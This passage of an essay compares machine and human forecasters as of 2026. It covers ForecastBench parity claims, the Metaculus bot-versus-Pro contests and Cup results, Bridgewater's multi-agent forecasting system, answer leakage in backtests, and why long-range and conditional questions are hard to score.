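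Delay also removes the limit on the loss from a poor prior. Suppose hypothesis C is true, and people give it one chance in 1,000 and hypothesis A the rest. If they learn each answer to D* and update on it before making the next forecast, they lose at most about 10 bits more in total than someone sure of C. On average, C overtakes A after about 31 answers. But if they have to make 1,000 forecasts before the first answer arrives, they lose an average of 0.32 bits on each, or about 320 bits in total.

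Developers could train models on questions that resolve quickly and hope that the skill carries over to slow ones. Some of it probably would, such as the habit of checking base rates. But quickly resolved questions can't show whether a trend that has held for months will hold for decades, so applying those lessons to long-range questions still depends on the human prior.

Old long-range questions are hard to use as a substitute. A developer could ask a model to forecast the year 2000 from documents written before 1990, but if the model was trained on today's text, its training data already describes what happened. Training a model only on older text would avoid this, but there is much less of it and it is less varied.

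Outcomes can't correct the prior when a question is never answered or is answered too late. If a city builds one of two proposed transport systems, it will find out how well that one works but not whether the other would have been better. A person asking whether a machine's plan contains a hidden flaw may find out only after the flaw has done damage. On questions like these, people would have to rely on arguments and on forecasters' records in other fields.

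## How machine forecasters compare with people

As of autumn 2026, the best machine forecasters are about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. The machines are mostly language models with extra software that searches the news and combines several forecasts. Some tests compare them with the best individuals in a contest, others with a pool of experts, and others with a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

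### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with 500 questions in each round. A program writes half of them from templates and regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. Nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit, so a model cannot have memorised them.

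The human opponents are 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024, working largely alone. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of their forecasts on each question, which combines about eight people on average. One reader of the institute's *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future* thought this unfair to the machines, since it compares a single model with a crowd. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that the comparison is unfair to the humans, because superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but people in the earlier tournament did forecast better in teams.

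The latest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If a forecaster scores 0.04 where the market scores 0.09, the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. To get the published index, the institute averages these adjusted scores, adds the market's average Brier score, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. A higher index is better, and always answering 50% gives an index of 50.

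*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress. The institute projected that models would catch up overall in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. It expected them to catch up in June on dataset questions, which a program writes, and in August on market questions.

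Models caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than projected. They matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and a system from Cassi AI passed superforecasters on market questions at the end of June. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which lists systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. A system can be slightly worse than superforecasters and still be statistically indistinguishable from them, so the November projection may have been more accurate than the July announcement suggests.

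*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports market-question scores for 11 August of 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. The difference is about 0.005 Brier points, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

Index scores from different dates are not comparable. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the nearest machine at 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen 4.7 points, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market's average Brier score, which is used to calculate every forecaster's index, had risen by more than a third. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn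 2026.

### How much comes from the market price

On market questions, the superforecasters saw the market's price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and many of the models are given it too. Dominus estimates that submitting that price as the forecast would earn an index of about 70.9. Three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries score no higher. The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the price. Without it they typically score 51.5, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and with it they score 68.1, still below the estimate for copying the price.

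Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The model may have copied those prices, but a good independent forecast would also be close to a good price. A respectable score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of a model's own judgement.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters are both well above the copying level. Of 527 entries, only these two also seem to beat the fresher price from the day the forecasts were due. However, about 90 entries are close enough to that price that their true advantage could be zero, and chance alone would make about two of those 90 appear to beat it. Dominus replies that other people had singled out both Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand, so they were not found by searching through 527 results. That is a good answer for the superforecasters but less convincing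 for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its position on the same leaderboard.

Other evidence suggests that models rely heavily on market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that leading models add almost no information to the price in a busy market, and that larger models add no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added roughly ten times as much, though only one round of their forecasts is available.

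The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but a single decision is weak evidence that certainty was justified.

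### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs contests between bots and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their forecasting records and clear explanations of their reasoning. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the January to April 2026 contest, in which ten Pros answered 99 questions that bots also answered. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions.

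The bot team's score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to what happened. If the bot team gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 70%, the bot team scores about −15. The table shows the bot team's average score in each contest.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
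| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. A score of −1.25 corresponds to about 99%. This smaller gap could easily be due to chance, and detecting a gap of that size would take about 830 questions instead of 99.

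Nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. But the Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question, so their individual scores already reflected some of the benefit of working in a group. They also had three days per question. The bots had only the last hour and a half, though the news was freshest then.

The 2026 interval is less than half as wide as the previous one, with nearly the same number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts must have been much more similar. This may be because people now use the same tools. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, notes that Pros use language models too. If so, the contest is partly between machines working alone and machines working with people.

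Metaculus (2026) also tracks individual models that all receive the same simple instructions. In February it projected that they could pass the site's community forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The community forecast is a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In May the models were close to it but apparently not past it. The elaborate bots in the table are ahead of these models, so they may pass the Pros before mid-2027.

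### The first machine to win a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and runs for four months at a time, with new questions each week. Its rankings compare machines with the best individuals in a large field. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that, before 2026, a simple Metaculus bot placed 37th of 551 in one Cup and 23rd of 539 in the next. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that an elaborate system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026.

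A machine won for the first time in the summer Cup, which ended in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, machines came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

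The article gives the rankings but not the scores, so it does not show how far the winner finished ahead of the best person or whether the winner beat the community forecast. The community forecast is hard to beat; Metaculus reports that it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

Three machines in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than one entrant at the top of a large field. But the Cup also rewards speed. Metaculus averages scores over time, so a forecaster gains by updating soon after news breaks, and a bot can check the news all night. The people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and they compete for a prize of only $5,000. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

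### How a leading system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that forecasts yes/no questions in four steps.

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results and uses them to choose its next search.
2. Each copy gives a probability and its reasons, and the program averages the ten probabilities.
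3. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the reasons, such as two different figures for how often something happens, and searches for evidence to settle them. If it is highly confident in a new forecast, that forecast replaces the average.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

This is the extremising formula from the section on combining judgements, with *a* = √3 (about 1.73). It turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues use it because language models tend to hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be justified. They took this value of *a* from earlier work instead of fitting it to their own questions.

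The table shows Brier scores on questions from the 2024 round of ForecastBench, for which superforecasters and members of the public had also given forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Public, median | 0.1451 |
| OpenAI's o3 model by itself | 0.1221 |
| One copy with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten copies | 0.1140 |
| After the supervisor's changes | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1110 |
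| Full system, including the formula | 0.1076 |

The full system's lead over superforecasters is too small to be statistically significant. The lead remained when Alur and colleagues applied the same formula to the superforecasters' median, even with the value of *a* that worked best for the superforecasters.

Search made a large difference. The averaged forecasts with search scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1230 without it. Earlier researchers had found that search did not help, which Alur and colleagues attribute partly to weaker methods, in which a model wrote a few queries at the start and could not follow up on what it found. Those models also often had the market price, which already reflects much of the news.

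The supervisor helped only because it could do more research. A supervisor that just read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than a simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. This resembles the finding that debate helps a judge who can check the claims.

The system did less well against busy prediction markets. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, making forecasts on five dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower scores are better.

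### Answers that leak into the past

Most of these results come from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened while the program is meant to hide everything published after a certain date. Alur and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Paleka and others, describe hiding this later information as surprisingly difficult. For example, a model asked whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024 might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article that was updated after the cutoff date and gives the answer.

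The researchers had another model check the search results for such leaks, and estimated that about 1.65% of results contained one. Removing every forecast it flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. That is reassuring, but the checker missed nine of the 25 leaks that the researchers found when they went through 502 results by hand.

The system also forecast live markets, whose outcomes could not leak because they were not yet known. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, it scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), a difference that chance could explain. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than always forecasting 50%.

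*AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on earlier claims that models had beaten expert forecasters, because most relied on backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known. In one backtest on 177 old Metaculus questions, a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). But the model was ahead only after its forecasts were adjusted with a calibration formula that was not applied to the crowd's, and its advantage did not hold on other questions. Telling a model to ignore what it already knows does not make backtests reliable, since models are poor at pretending not to know something.

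### Pooling machines with each other and with people

Combining the market price with a less accurate machine forecast can still improve on the price, if the machine makes different mistakes. Alur and colleagues found that the best mixture on the busy markets gave about two-thirds of the weight to the price and one-third to Bridgewater's system, so a market price of 60% and a system forecast of 90% would give 70%. The mixture scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the system's 0.126. This conflicts with Vaticinus's finding that models add almost nothing to the price, perhaps because Bridgewater's system does much more research than a typical model on ForecastBench.

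On the easier ForecastBench markets, the mixture did slightly worse than the system alone. The system's input already included the market price, so mixing the price in again added little information.

Pooling bots has helped only up to a point. In the spring 2026 contest, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. The bots probably made many of the same errors. In a Metaculus survey of the developers, nine of the ten best-placed outside respondents used the same model, GPT-5.4, for their final forecasts. One developer included xAI's Grok because its forecasts tended to differ from the other models'.

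People also forecast better with a machine's help. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. That model is now old, and the experiment does not show whether people can still improve the best machines' forecasts. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI as he would another professional forecaster.

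### Questions that take years or depend on a choice

All these contests favour questions with quick answers. The spring contest between Pros and bots covered questions that resolved by May, and a Cup lasts four months. Riviere thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but good machine forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how a system from the company FutureSearch forecast whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system gave a probability of 7%, with sensible reasons such as the large number of viruses involved. The forecast may be excellent, but nobody can score it until 2040.

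Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how a new policy would affect crime. These are hard to score, since the government may never adopt the policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think models are still behind the best superforecasters.

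### Whether people and machines had the same data

No test so far has given people and machines exactly the same data. The table shows how close the main ones come.

| Test | Same for both sides | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, summer 2026 | Types of question, and often a market price | The questions themselves, and two years between the forecasts | Too close to call |
| Bridgewater's system on the 2024 questions | Questions, and in principle the latest date of the evidence | The machine forecast afterwards and did its own searches | Too close to call |
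| Metaculus Pros and bots, spring 2026 | Questions and closing times | Three days with discussion for Pros, 90 minutes for bots | Too close to call |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Questions and public information | How much each entrant read and how often they updated | Machines first, second and fifth |

The market questions in Bridgewater's backtest are perhaps the closest to a fair comparison, because both the system and the superforecasters could see the market price. The system scored 0.075 and the superforecasters 0.074, where lower is better. Without the price, the system scored 0.085. There were only 76 of these questions, and the system may still have benefited from leaks.

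Giving a person and a language model the same documents would still not give them equal information, because the model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, and the person has experience that the model lacks. One contest, Prophet Arena, fixes the news articles that models receive, but no group of people forecasts from the same articles.

The evidence suggests that the machines' accuracy comes from advantages that people can recognise. Bridgewater's system improved when better search gave it more data, when averaging removed noise, and when a formula corrected for excessive caution. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that machines generally have worse judgement than people but make up for it with speed. In half an hour, Preseen's system can do research that would take the paper's author a week. For one Cup question, it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

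None of these tests shows that a machine has a better prior. To show that, researchers would need many questions on which people and a machine had considered the same evidence and still disagreed, as they might about hypotheses A and C. They could start with Metaculus, which highlights questions on which human and machine forecasts diverge. But a person and a machine may also disagree because one has read something the other missed, so researchers would first have to show each side what the other had found and see whether they still disagreed.
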